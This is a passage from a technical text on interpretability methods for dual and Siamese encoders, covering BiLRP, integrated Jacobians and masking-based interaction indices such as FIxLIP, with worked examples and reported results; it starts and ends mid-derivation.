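The fraction in the rule has a convenient structure, however. Its numerator is a product of one factor for *x* and one for *x′*, and so is its denominator, because the sum over all pairs equals the sum over *l* times the sum over *l′*. Now suppose that the relevance in some layer has the form

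$$R_{kk'}=\sum_{m=1}^{h}R_{km}\,R'_{k'm}$$

Substituting this into the rule gives the layer below the same form, with

$$R_{jm}=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_l a_l\,\rho(w_{lk})}\,R_{km}$$

and the corresponding expression for *x′*. The top layer has this form too: *R<sub>km</sub>* is the value of coordinate *m* if *k* = *m* and zero otherwise. So the form holds all the way down to the input. The last formula is nothing more than ordinary LRP on a single input, in the variant called LRP-*γ*. The whole method reduces to

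$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(f_m,x')$$

where ⊗ is the outer product, the table of every value in one heatmap times every value in the other. In practice, one runs LRP once for each embedding coordinate on each input, multiplies the two heatmaps that belong to the same coordinate, and adds up the *h* tables. The result is identical to that of the pair rule.

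This takes 2*h* backward passes. The work at each layer grows with 2*h* times the number of units, instead of the number of units squared. With an embedding of 100 coordinates, the first layer of VGG-16 needs about 210 million values instead of 1.1 trillion. The saving shrinks as *h* grows, and language encoders often have hundreds of coordinates. With a 768-coordinate encoder, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024, *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*) needed 1,536 passes per sentence pair, which took about two minutes on a 12 GB graphics card.

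Memory can be a tighter limit than running time. Opitz and colleagues note that the heatmaps for one input fill a table with a row for each embedding coordinate and a column for each input value. With 768 embedding coordinates and a text of 100 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, the table has 59 million entries. Summing the relevance values within each token before taking the outer products reduces this to 76,800 and does not change the final token-by-token matrix, because multiplication distributes over addition.

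The factored form also saves computation on large collections, because a photograph's heatmaps do not depend on the photograph it is compared with. A user can store them and combine them later, as Vasileiou and Eberle suggest. With a 100-coordinate encoder, explaining every pair among 1,000 photographs this way takes 100,000 backward passes, whereas recomputing the heatmaps for each of the 499,500 pairs would take almost 100 million.

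Eberle and colleagues point out that the formula can also combine heatmaps from methods other than LRP, but that the result then loses its justification by deep Taylor decomposition.

### Conservation and bias terms

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the entries of the BiLRP matrix sum exactly to the similarity score for every value of *γ*, so a correct sum is not evidence that *γ* has a good value. With *γ* = 0, BiLRP gives the same matrix as Hessian × Product, because LRP with unmodified weights is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks.

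Most real encoders have biases. If *h*<sub>1</sub> in the worked example has a bias of 1, its values rise from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4, and the score becomes 3×4 + 1×3 = 15. If the implementation treats the bias as one more contribution, the *γ* = 0 matrix still adds up to 9. The missing 6 comes from multiplying the bias on each side by the features on the other and the two biases by each other, so none of it belongs to a pair of features. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would bring the total back to 15, but it would attribute the bias's contribution to the features.

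Relevance lost in the heatmaps also compounds. The entries of the outer product of two heatmaps sum to the product of the heatmaps' totals, so if each heatmap retains 90% of its coordinate's value, the outer product retains 81% of the product of those values. An LRP implementation that looks acceptable on a classifier can therefore lose noticeably more relevance when used in BiLRP.

### Settings for image encoders

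Eberle and colleagues use the last feature layer of VGG-16 as their main embedding. They vary *γ* with depth, counting convolution, ReLU and pooling layers separately:

| Layers of VGG-16 | Setting |
|---|---|
| 25–31 | *γ* = 0 |
| 18–24 | *γ* = 0.1 |
| 11–17 | *γ* = 0.25 |
| 2–10 | *γ* = 0.5 |
| 1 | a special rule for pixels |

The schedule leaves the top of the network unmodified and increasingly favours positive weights closer to the pixels. Layer 1 needs its own rule, *z*<sup>B</sup>, because pixel values have lower and upper limits and, unlike activations after a ReLU, can be negative. The rule accounts for both limits, so dark pixels can receive relevance as well as bright ones.

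For a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, the embedding has 8,192 coordinates, so BiLRP would take 16,384 passes per pair. Eberle and colleagues reduce this to 200 passes by adding a final layer that multiplies the embedding by a random matrix and outputs 100 numbers. Random projections preserve dot products on average, but not for each pair. With independent Gaussian entries, the projected score of two vectors of length one has a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.14 around the true cosine. BiLRP explains this projected score, not the original one. Eberle and colleagues found that 100 dimensions gave enough detail, but using more dimensions or repeating the analysis with another random matrix would be prudent for a close comparison between two search results.

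To make the output small enough to look at, Eberle and colleagues sum the values over patches of 8 by 8 pixels. This leaves 256 patches per photograph and 65,536 pairs, and keeps the total unchanged. They then discard weak values and connect the remaining patches with lines, red for positive values and blue for negative ones. They raise the strength of each line to a power that varies between datasets. With their settings for ordinary photographs, a connection at half the maximum displayed strength gets only about a quarter of the full opacity. This makes strong matches, such as an eye with an eye, easy to see, but it can hide a similarity that many weak pairs produce together. The visible lines may not add up to the score, so the full matrix is better for numerical claims.

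Later applications made simpler choices. Kauffmann and colleagues computed the heatmaps for ResNet-50 encoders with Zennit, a software library for LRP, and kept its default parameters. After training, the batch normalisation layers of a ResNet-50 only scale and shift their inputs by fixed amounts, so LRP can treat them as linear layers with a bias. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) used unmodified weights throughout and patches of 15 by 15 pixels. In a ReLU network, leaving the weights unmodified makes BiLRP the same as Hessian × Product. Readers therefore need to know the propagation rules and the value of *γ* to interpret a BiLRP matrix, as they do with LRP.

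### What transformers need

Many text and image encoders are transformers, which represent an input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and mix information between the tokens in attention layers. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 also uses an attention layer, in place of a final average. The rules described so far do not cover these networks, because attention and layer normalisation are neither linear layers nor ReLUs.

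An attention layer outputs weighted averages of its tokens:

$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$$

The layer computes the weights *p<sub>ij</sub>* afresh from the tokens of each input, so a token affects the output both through its content *x<sub>i</sub>* and through the weights. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input fails to preserve the total whenever the scores behind the weights covary with the tokens. The scores normally do covary with the tokens, since the layer computes them from those tokens.

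Layer normalisation causes a larger error. It subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. A simpler division shows the problem. Let a unit output *x*<sub>1</sub>/(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), which is 0.75 for the input (3, 1). Gradient times input assigns 3/16 to the first feature and −3/16 to the second, a total of zero. The total has to be zero, because scaling both features by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. For layer normalisation, Ali and colleagues derive

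$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and *ε* is 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

In a pairwise matrix the collapse also distorts individual cells. The total of row *i* is

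$$\sum_{i'}R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}\Big(\sum_{i'}R'_{i'm}\Big)$$

If every heatmap for the second input adds up to zero, so does every row, whatever the similarity score. Negative values in the same row must then offset each positive match. In text encoders, Vasileiou and Eberle found that Hessian × Product gave many token pairs negative scores, which made the relevant matches hard to pick out.

The solution is to treat the factors that cause the problem as constants during the backward pass. These are the weights *p<sub>ij</sub>* in attention layers and the standard deviation in layer normalisation. Both layers then become linear for the purpose of the explanation, so the usual LRP rule applies. In code, `detach()` prevents differentiation through these values without changing the encoder's output. In the small example, holding the denominator at 4 gives the first feature 0.75 and the second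 0, which add up to the output.

Most transformers also replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the usual solution, an identity rule that passes relevance through the function unchanged, and notes that early versions of LRP for transformers left it out. Vasileiou and Eberle use this rule for the BERT-type encoders they study. They use LRP with *γ* = 0 for all other layers, so their BiLRP differs from Hessian × Product only in the special rules.

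Ali and colleagues measured the benefit on classifiers by replacing all words of a text with a placeholder, restoring them from most to least relevant, and tracking the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, the area under the curve was 0.847 for plain gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention rule alone, 0.907 with the normalisation rule alone, and 0.908 with both. On tweets labelled by emotion, the figures were 0.652, 0.675, 0.735 and 0.750, in the same order. The normalisation rule accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets, as expected from the equations.

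The rules also help with pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle trained a text encoder to count the nouns that two sentences share, so they knew which pairs of tokens should matter. The average cosine similarity between the matrix and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Even comparing token embeddings directly, without a backward pass, reached 0.67. In a separate check on 300 samples, the encoder's output was correlated with the totals from BiLRP but not with those from Hessian × Product. Setting the biases to zero removed most of the remaining gap between the BiLRP totals and the output.

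Holding a factor constant means that features get no credit for their effect on the output through that factor. In the example with the denominator, the second feature gets no credit even though increasing it would lower the output. In attention, tokens get credit for the content they pass on, but not for helping to determine which tokens the layer attends to. If a word matters mainly because it directs attention to another word, BiLRP with these rules will tend to credit the other word.

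*Playing the network backward* (2026) contrasts this approach with AttnLRP, which also propagates relevance through the computation of the attention weights. In tests on image classifiers, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (*HiLRP*, 2026) found that the AttnLRP rule for these weights retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when they held the weights constant. On one standard vision transformer, the AttnLRP rule located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. If the same fractions applied to every heatmap of an encoder, a BiLRP matrix would retain about 0.08 of the score with the AttnLRP rule and 0.67 with constant weights. This favours constant weights for pairwise work, where the aim is to split a score into parts.

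Token values also mix content with position, because a transformer adds an encoding of each token's position to the token. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers should attribute relevance to these positions too. Two logos in the same corner of two photographs could match partly because of their position, and a matrix of patch pairs alone would not separate the effect of position from that of appearance.

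Cosine similarity raises the same difficulty as layer normalisation because it does not change when an embedding is scaled. Nishankar and colleagues, who compute heatmaps for the cosine between two views of an image, therefore hold the lengths of the embeddings constant. With BiLRP, it is enough to explain the dot product and divide the resulting matrix by the two lengths.

Errors in applying these rules are easy to miss. Nishankar and colleagues found that some normalisation layers in timm, a widely used library of image models, bypass a rule attached to their parent class. The program runs without an error message, but the relevance of each token then adds up to zero. On five image networks that combine attention with other kinds of layer, extending AttnLRP without the missing rules made relevance vanish or grow several times over, yet the heatmaps still highlighted the right objects. Their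 software therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule. A BiLRP user can also check the total of each coordinate's heatmap against that coordinate's value. This is more informative than checking the total of the whole matrix against the score, because errors in different coordinates can cancel in the sum.

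## Computing pairwise relevance by integrating derivatives: integrated Jacobians

Integrated Jacobians need only derivatives, which ordinary training software can compute for any differentiable network, whereas BiLRP needs a suitable propagation rule for every kind of layer in the encoder. Hessian × Product also uses derivatives, but only at the two real inputs, while integrated Jacobians average them over a series of inputs leading from an uninformative reference input to each real input. The user has to choose the reference, the number of steps and the layer to attribute to, instead of propagation rules.

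### Integrated gradients for one input

The method extends integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for models with a single input. They start from a weakness of plain gradients. The function *f(x)* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 its derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives the feature no credit, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients use the average derivative along the straight line from a reference *r* to *x*:

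$$\phi_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With *r* = 0 and *x* = 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In general, the attributions add up to *f(x)* − *f(r)*.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line from the reference to the input give the same total, but may treat two interchangeable features differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives such features equal credit. They also criticise LRP because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, whereas integrated gradients always give the same ones because they depend only on the function's derivatives.

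### From one input to two encoders

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended the idea to pairs of texts. Moeller and colleagues (the same first author, with his name spelled differently) later generalised it to dual encoders such as CLIP. Let the score be *f(a, b)* = *g(a)*·*h(b)*, with references *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>* for the two inputs. The derivation starts from

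$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

The two subtractions remove the part of the score that remains when a reference replaces one of the inputs. They remove *f(r<sub>a</sub>, r<sub>b</sub>)* twice, so the last term adds it back once. Any difference between two values of a function is an integral of its derivative, and applying this to both inputs gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j=\sum_{i,j}\sum_k\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\int_{r_b}^{b}\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j$$

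where *k* runs over the embedding coordinates. The double integral separates because *g* does not depend on *y* and *h* does not depend on *x*. A network that processes both inputs together would not allow this step. Integrating along straight lines then gives the attribution matrix

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j,\qquad J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

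and the corresponding expression for *J<sup>b</sup>*. The table of derivatives of all embedding coordinates with respect to all input features is called the Jacobian, hence the method's name.

The factor (*a* − *r<sub>a</sub>*)<sub>*i*</sub> *J<sup>a</sup><sub>ki</sub>* is the integrated-gradients heatmap for embedding coordinate *k*. The matrix is therefore a sum of outer products of heatmaps, as in BiLRP, but with integrated gradients in place of LRP. Users can store and reuse the heatmaps in the same way.

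### A worked example

Take *g(a)* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> and *h(b)* = *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, so that each embedding has a single coordinate. Let *a* = (2, 3) and *b* = (1, 2), and let both references be zero. The embeddings are 6 and 3, and the score is 18.

On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the derivative of *g* with respect to *a*<sub>1</sub> is the current value of *a*<sub>2</sub>, which grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. The derivative with respect to *a*<sub>2</sub> averages 1. Multiplying by the feature values gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. Both derivatives of *h* are always 1, so the features of *b* contribute 1 and 2. The attribution matrix is

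$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\3&6\end{pmatrix}$$

and its entries add up to 18. Hessian × Product would use the derivatives at the real input, 3 and 2, which gives the matrix [[6, 12], [6, 12]] and a total of 36.

The matrix can have the correct total and still not predict what happens when someone deletes a feature. Each row sums to 9 because the method splits the credit between the two features of *a*, but setting either one to zero makes the product zero and removes all 18.

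### What belongs to the reference

Now let *g(a)* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + 1. The score rises to 7 × 3 = 21. The derivatives don't change, so the matrix is the same and still adds up to 18. The remaining 3 is *f(r<sub>a</sub>, b)*, the score of *b* against an empty *a*. The other two reference scores are zero because *h* is zero at its reference. BiLRP loses relevance to bias terms in much the same way.

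To measure the missing amount, it is enough to embed the two references and compute the three reference scores. Ordinary integrated gradients can attribute the part that depends on one input alone to that input's features. In the example, the 3 splits into 1 for *b*<sub>1</sub> and 2 for *b*<sub>2</sub>.

For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, as references. They treat all three reference scores as approximately zero, so that the matrix approximately adds up to the similarity score. This assumption about the encoder can fail badly for two inputs of the same kind. If two photographs both have the black image as their reference and the score is the cosine, then *f(r<sub>a</sub>, r<sub>b</sub>)* is exactly 1, because the black image is identical to itself. If the photographs have a cosine of 0.8 with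 each other and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the black image, the matrix adds up to 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.2 instead of 0.8.

That total has a clear meaning, since the starting expression factors into

$$\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

The matrix always explains how well the two embeddings match when each is measured from the embedding of its reference instead of from zero. So it is a mistake to divide a cell by the original score and report the result as a percentage of the similarity.

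The reference also determines which features can receive credit. Every entry in row *i* contains the factor (*a* − *r<sub>a</sub>*)<sub>*i*</sub>, so with a black reference and attribution to pixels, a black pixel gets zero in every pair. If the model uses black lettering on a white label as a shortcut, the lettering will therefore seem irrelevant, though the white pixels around it may not. Repeating the computation with a grey or white reference can reveal the problem. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, average over several references from the training data instead of choosing one.

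### Two answers for text encoders

Möller and colleagues wanted a matrix whose entries add up exactly to the score, which requires a reference that scores zero against every text. A reference whose embedding is the zero vector would guarantee this, but such a text is hard to find. They therefore use a sequence of padding tokens as long as the text, and subtract its embedding from the text's embedding. Applying the same subtraction to the reference makes its embedding zero.

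With this shift, the score has to be a dot product, because a zero vector has no direction and its cosine with any vector is undefined. The shift also changes the dot products, so Möller and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders for five epochs on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and ratings, multiplied by 100. S-MPNet and S-distillRoBERTa had already been trained on sentence similarity, while RoBERTa had only been trained as a language model.

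| Encoder | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues call S-MPNet's loss of 1.7 points modest. That figure compares cosines, but the exact attributions add up to the dot product, which scores 5 points below the standard model's cosine. Dividing the attribution matrix by the lengths of the two shifted embeddings would make its entries add up to the adjusted model's cosine, as with BiLRP.

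For an audit, the fine-tuning matters more than the lost points because it produces a new encoder. A shortcut in the encoder already in use may be weaker, stronger or absent in the new one.

The follow-up paper, *Approximate attributions for off-the-shelf Siamese transformers* (2024), therefore leaves the model unchanged, which makes the total only approximate. According to Opitz and colleagues, who include Möller, these attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. This is to be expected, because subtracting a constant vector from every embedding changes none of the encoder's derivatives. For the same weights, the same reference and a dot product, the matrices before and after the shift are identical, and only the score they add up to changes. Any disagreement between the two variants must therefore come from the fine-tuning or from the treatment of cosine. But a high correlation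 only means that the two matrices have similar patterns, and their totals can still be quite different.

With an unmodified encoder, the reference's embedding normally isn't zero, so the user can treat the scaling to length one as the encoder's last layer. The derivatives then include each feature's effect on the embedding's length. Alternatively, the user can explain the dot product and then divide the matrix by the two embeddings' lengths. The two procedures give different matrices, so reports of results should name the one used.

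### How many steps

In practice, Moeller and colleagues replace the integral with a sum, evaluating the derivatives at *N* equally spaced points, α = 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1. In the worked example, 50 steps give a total of 18.36 instead of 18. Taking the midpoint of each interval would give exactly 18 even with one step, because the example's derivatives change at a constant rate, which those of real encoders generally don't.

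Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 gradient evaluations enough for integrated gradients. Text encoders can need many more. Möller and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the sum of the matrix and the score for several layers of their adjusted models:

| Encoder and layer | Steps | Error |
|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet, layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| S-MPNet, layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
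| S-MPNet, layers below 7 | 2,500 | not yet converging |
| RoBERTa, input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

RoBERTa is as deep as S-MPNet, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. The errors for all layers shrank quickly in S-distillRoBERTa, a shallower model.

One possible cause of slow convergence is normalisation, which can concentrate almost all of the change in a short stretch of the path. For example, suppose a unit outputs *x*<sub>1</sub>/(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.01), the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1). The output rises from 0 to 0.75, and half of that rise happens in the first 0.25% of the path. Fifty equally spaced steps miss most of this rise, so the attributions add up to only 0.13. With 2,500 steps they add up to 0.69.

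Users can detect this kind of error by comparing the sum of the matrix with the score for an adjusted model, or with all four terms of the starting expression for an unmodified one. For an unmodified model, comparing with the score alone would mix the integration error with the reference scores. As with BiLRP, this check can miss errors in single cells that cancel in the total.

The number of backward passes grows in proportion to the number of steps, because each pass gives the derivatives of one embedding coordinate at one point of the path. With 768 coordinates and 50 steps for each of the two inputs, a pair takes 76,800 backward passes, compared with 1,536 for BiLRP. With 2,500 steps, it takes 3.84 million. The points on the path are independent of each other, so a graphics card can process many of them in one batch.

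A user who only wants to know what one word of a caption matches can avoid most of this work. Adding up the word's columns on the text side gives a single vector

$$v_k=\sum_{j\in\text{word}}J^b_{kj}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

and the word's heatmap on the image is the ordinary integrated gradients of the number *g(x)*·*v*. That takes one backward pass per step. Forward-mode differentiation, which computes the effect of one change in the input on all outputs at once, gives *v* with one pass per step too. With 50 steps on each side, the whole computation takes 100 passes.

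### Which layer to attribute to

A transformer keeps one vector for each token or image patch in every layer, so the vectors in a hidden layer can serve as the input and the layers after it as the encoder. The path runs from the reference's hidden vectors to those of the real input. Summing over the coordinates of each vector gives one value for each pair of tokens, or for each pair of a token and a patch. Moeller and colleagues use the second-to-last hidden layer of CLIP's encoders and 50 steps along the path. A hook, which is a small function that PyTorch runs during the forward pass, inserts the interpolated vectors without changes to the model's code.

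Computing attributions at deep layers takes less computation because each backward pass is shorter and, at least in S-MPNet, fewer integration steps are enough. But after many attention layers, the vectors correspond only loosely to the input at their own position. In the phrase "not good", the vector at "good" may already contain the negation by layer 9. In a photograph, the vector at a patch of sky next to a watermark may hold information about the watermark. A large value for that patch therefore means that its vector contributed to the match, but the sky itself may not have.

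Moeller and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The obvious remedy is to attribute to the input itself, but this needs the most computation. Covering a suspected watermark in the image and recomputing the matrix is a check that takes less computation. If the large value on the sky disappears, it depended on the watermark.

The choice of layer also affects the signs of the attributions. Across 1,000 test pairs, Möller and colleagues found that 38% of S-MPNet's attributions to layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those to the output layer were positive. In one example, the word "poorly" counted against the match at layers 7 and 11 but not at the output. After the last layer, a sentence transformer usually only averages the token vectors, so attributions to the output are dot products between finished vectors and can't show how a mismatch affected the computation in earlier layers. A matrix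 without negative values may therefore reflect the choice of layer, just as it may reflect the choice of *γ* in BiLRP.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues developed Integrated Hessians for models with a single input. An integrated-gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time, which shows how much feature *j* affects the importance of feature *i*. For two different features the result is

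$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-r_i)(x_j-r_j)\int_0^1\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(r+\alpha\beta(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second-order attributions of Butler and colleagues are the same as these values. Each feature also has a value for itself, and all the values add up to *f(x)* − *f(r)*.

One could apply integrated Hessians to an embedding model by joining *a* and *b* into one long input, but the matrix would differ from the one integrated Jacobians give. In the worked example, where the score is 18, only 8 goes to pairs with one feature from each input. The pair *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> gets 4, and the remaining 6 is split among the four individual features. Integrated Jacobians assign all 18 to pairs across the inputs because they vary the two inputs independently and include only changes that involve both. This makes them suitable for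 showing which features the encoder matched between the inputs, but they leave out the interaction between the two features of *a*, which integrated Hessians capture.

Integrated Hessians also need second derivatives within one input, and in a ReLU network these are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. Integrated Jacobians, like Hessian × Product, need only first derivatives, so they work on unmodified ReLU encoders.

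### Interaction-CAM and Hessian × Product

With references of zero and a single step, the formula for *A<sub>ij</sub>* reduces to

$$a_i\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial b_j}\Big)b_j$$

Moeller and colleagues identify this special case with Interaction-CAM, a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) for explaining contrastive image encoders. Interaction-CAM extends Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting a layer's feature maps by their gradients. Taylor-CAM, from *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2020), extends Grad-CAM to pairs in a related way.

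The equivalence holds for a simplified form of Interaction-CAM. The version that Sammani and colleagues published pools each feature map over the whole image, then multiplies the pooled values of the two images channel by channel. It combines these products with a measure of how well the two images' gradients agree, and sets negative weights to zero. The output is one heatmap per image, so it doesn't show which region of one image goes with which region of the other.

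The single-step formula is the same as Hessian × Product, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. For a ReLU encoder without bias terms and with zero as the reference, the derivatives are the same all along the path, so integrated Jacobians give exactly the Hessian × Product matrix, including its noise, however many steps are used. Integration makes a difference when the encoder has biases, attention or normalisation layers, or when the reference isn't zero. A black image is usually not a zero reference, because most image pipelines subtract an average colour before the first layer.

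## Computing pairwise relevance from masked inputs alone

BiLRP and integrated Jacobians use the encoder's activations or derivatives, which someone using an encoder through a web service usually can't access. Masking methods need only similarity scores. The user hides parts of both inputs, scores the masked versions, and works out from the changes which parts raise the score together.

### The masking game

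The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features of both inputs, such as the patches of a photograph and the words of its caption. The payoff *ν(M)* of a set of features *M* is the similarity score when a neutral filler replaces every feature outside *M*.

Take a patch that shows a dog and the word "dog", and suppose that the encoder gives these scores:

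| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Patch and word | 0.30 |
| Patch only | 0.12 |
| Word only | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.08 |

The patch raises the score by 0.20 if the word is visible, but by only 0.04 if it isn't. The difference is the interaction between the patch and the word:

$$0.30-0.12-0.10+0.08=0.16$$

The derivation of integrated Jacobians starts from the same four terms, but it replaces each entire input with a reference, then splits the result over all pairs of features by integration. Masking replaces only one patch and one word, so it gives the value of that pair directly.

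The complication is that a real photograph has other patches and a real caption has other words, and the interaction can depend on which of them are visible. Suppose the caption also contains the word "spaniel". With "spaniel" hidden, the patch and "dog" interact with a strength of 0.16. With "spaniel" visible, the patch already has a good match, and the interaction with "dog" may fall to 0.04. A single value for the pair therefore has to be an average over contexts:

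$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w(S)\,\big[\nu(S\cup\{i,j\})-\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S\cup\{j\})+\nu(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all features, *S* is the set of other visible features, and the weights *w(S)* add up to 1.

The Banzhaf interaction gives every context the same weight. The weighted Banzhaf interaction makes each of the other features visible independently with probability *p*. In the example it equals 0.16(1 − *p*) + 0.04*p*, which is 0.124 for *p* = 0.3 and 0.076 for *p* = 0.7. The Shapley interaction index gives every size of context the same total weight, so with 226 features the contexts with one visible feature together get as much weight as all those with 112. (Other variants of Shapley interactions weight the sizes differently.) Marichal and Mathonet show in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010)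 that the Shapley interaction index is the average of the weighted Banzhaf index over all values of *p* from 0 to 1.

The choice of context makes no difference for some encoders. In the networks that Hamilton and colleagues study, which average their last feature map, the dot product makes the interaction between two locations the same in every context. This no longer holds with attention layers or cosine similarity.

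### FIxLIP

A photograph of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 2<sup>224</sup> contexts for every pair, so nobody can compute the average in full. FIxLIP, by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, approximates the whole game with a simpler one:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Game theorists call such a game two-additive, because it has a constant, a value for each feature and a value for each pair, but nothing for groups of three or more. With only one patch and one word, the formula reproduces the four scores exactly. The constant is 0.08, the patch has the value 0.04, the word has 0.02, and the pair has 0.16. With more features there are far more masks than coefficients, so FIxLIP chooses the coefficients that minimise a weighted squared error:

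$$\sum_{M\subseteq N}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\big(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of features and |*M*| is the number of visible ones. The weight of a mask is the probability of drawing it when each feature is visible with probability *p*. In practice, the method draws masks this way, computes their scores, and fits the coefficients by ordinary least squares. The pair coefficients of the best fit are the weighted Banzhaf interactions.

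The values for pairs within the photograph or within the caption, which BiLRP and integrated Jacobians leave out, should be read differently. A negative value for two patches of the same dog can mean that either patch is enough, so the second adds little once the first is visible.

#### The masking probability

An encoder is not trained on photographs with nine tenths of their patches missing, so its score for one may have little to do with how it treats ordinary photographs. A caption reduced to two words is also ambiguous. Raising *p* keeps more of each input visible. At *p* = 0.5, all masks have equal weight, and almost all hide about half of the features. At *p* = 0.7, a typical mask for 226 features hides about 68. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues mainly use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which take the same amount of computation, and find that 0.7 works best as long as less than half of the input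 is missing.

Even at *p* = 0.7, masks rarely hide fewer than 50 features, and sampling will never produce the intact input by chance. The values therefore describe how the encoder compares photographs with about 30% of their patches missing, rather than the original pair. A *p* closer to 1 would leave the inputs more intact, but two given features would then seldom be hidden together, so estimating their interaction would take many more samples.

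#### Why Banzhaf weights

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues include the better-known Shapley interactions for comparison. They prefer Banzhaf weights because *p* lets them control how much of the input stays visible, and because the computation is faster. The probability of a mask under *p* is a product of one factor for the image and one for the text, so the two parts can be drawn separately. Nobody knows whether Shapley weights can be factored in this way.

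Drawing image masks and text masks separately saves a lot of computation with a dual encoder, because the encoder can embed each masked image and each masked text once and then score all combinations. With *m*<sub>I</sub> image masks and *m*<sub>T</sub> text masks, *m*<sub>I</sub> + *m*<sub>T</sub> encoder passes give *m*<sub>I</sub> × *m*<sub>T</sub> scores. The experiments use 2<sup>21</sup> scores, about 2.1 million, per explanation. By default, the input with more features gets more masks. An image of 49 patches and a caption of 10 words get about 7,100 image masks and 300 text masks, which require about 7,400 encoder passes.

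Each masked caption appears in thousands of scores, so the scores are not independent. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues prove that the estimated fitting error is still correct on average, and they bound its variance. In the example, the bound guarantees only as much precision as about 280 independent masks would give, although the actual precision may be much better. The smaller of the two sets of masks limits the guarantee, so adding image masks can't make up for too few text masks.

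Independence also gives the cross-modal values, those for one patch and one word, a simple form. Let *g* and *h* be the image and text embeddings, scaled to length one, and let *S* and *T* be random sets of visible patches and words that leave out patch *i* and word *j*. Substituting the dot product into the four-term expression and averaging gives

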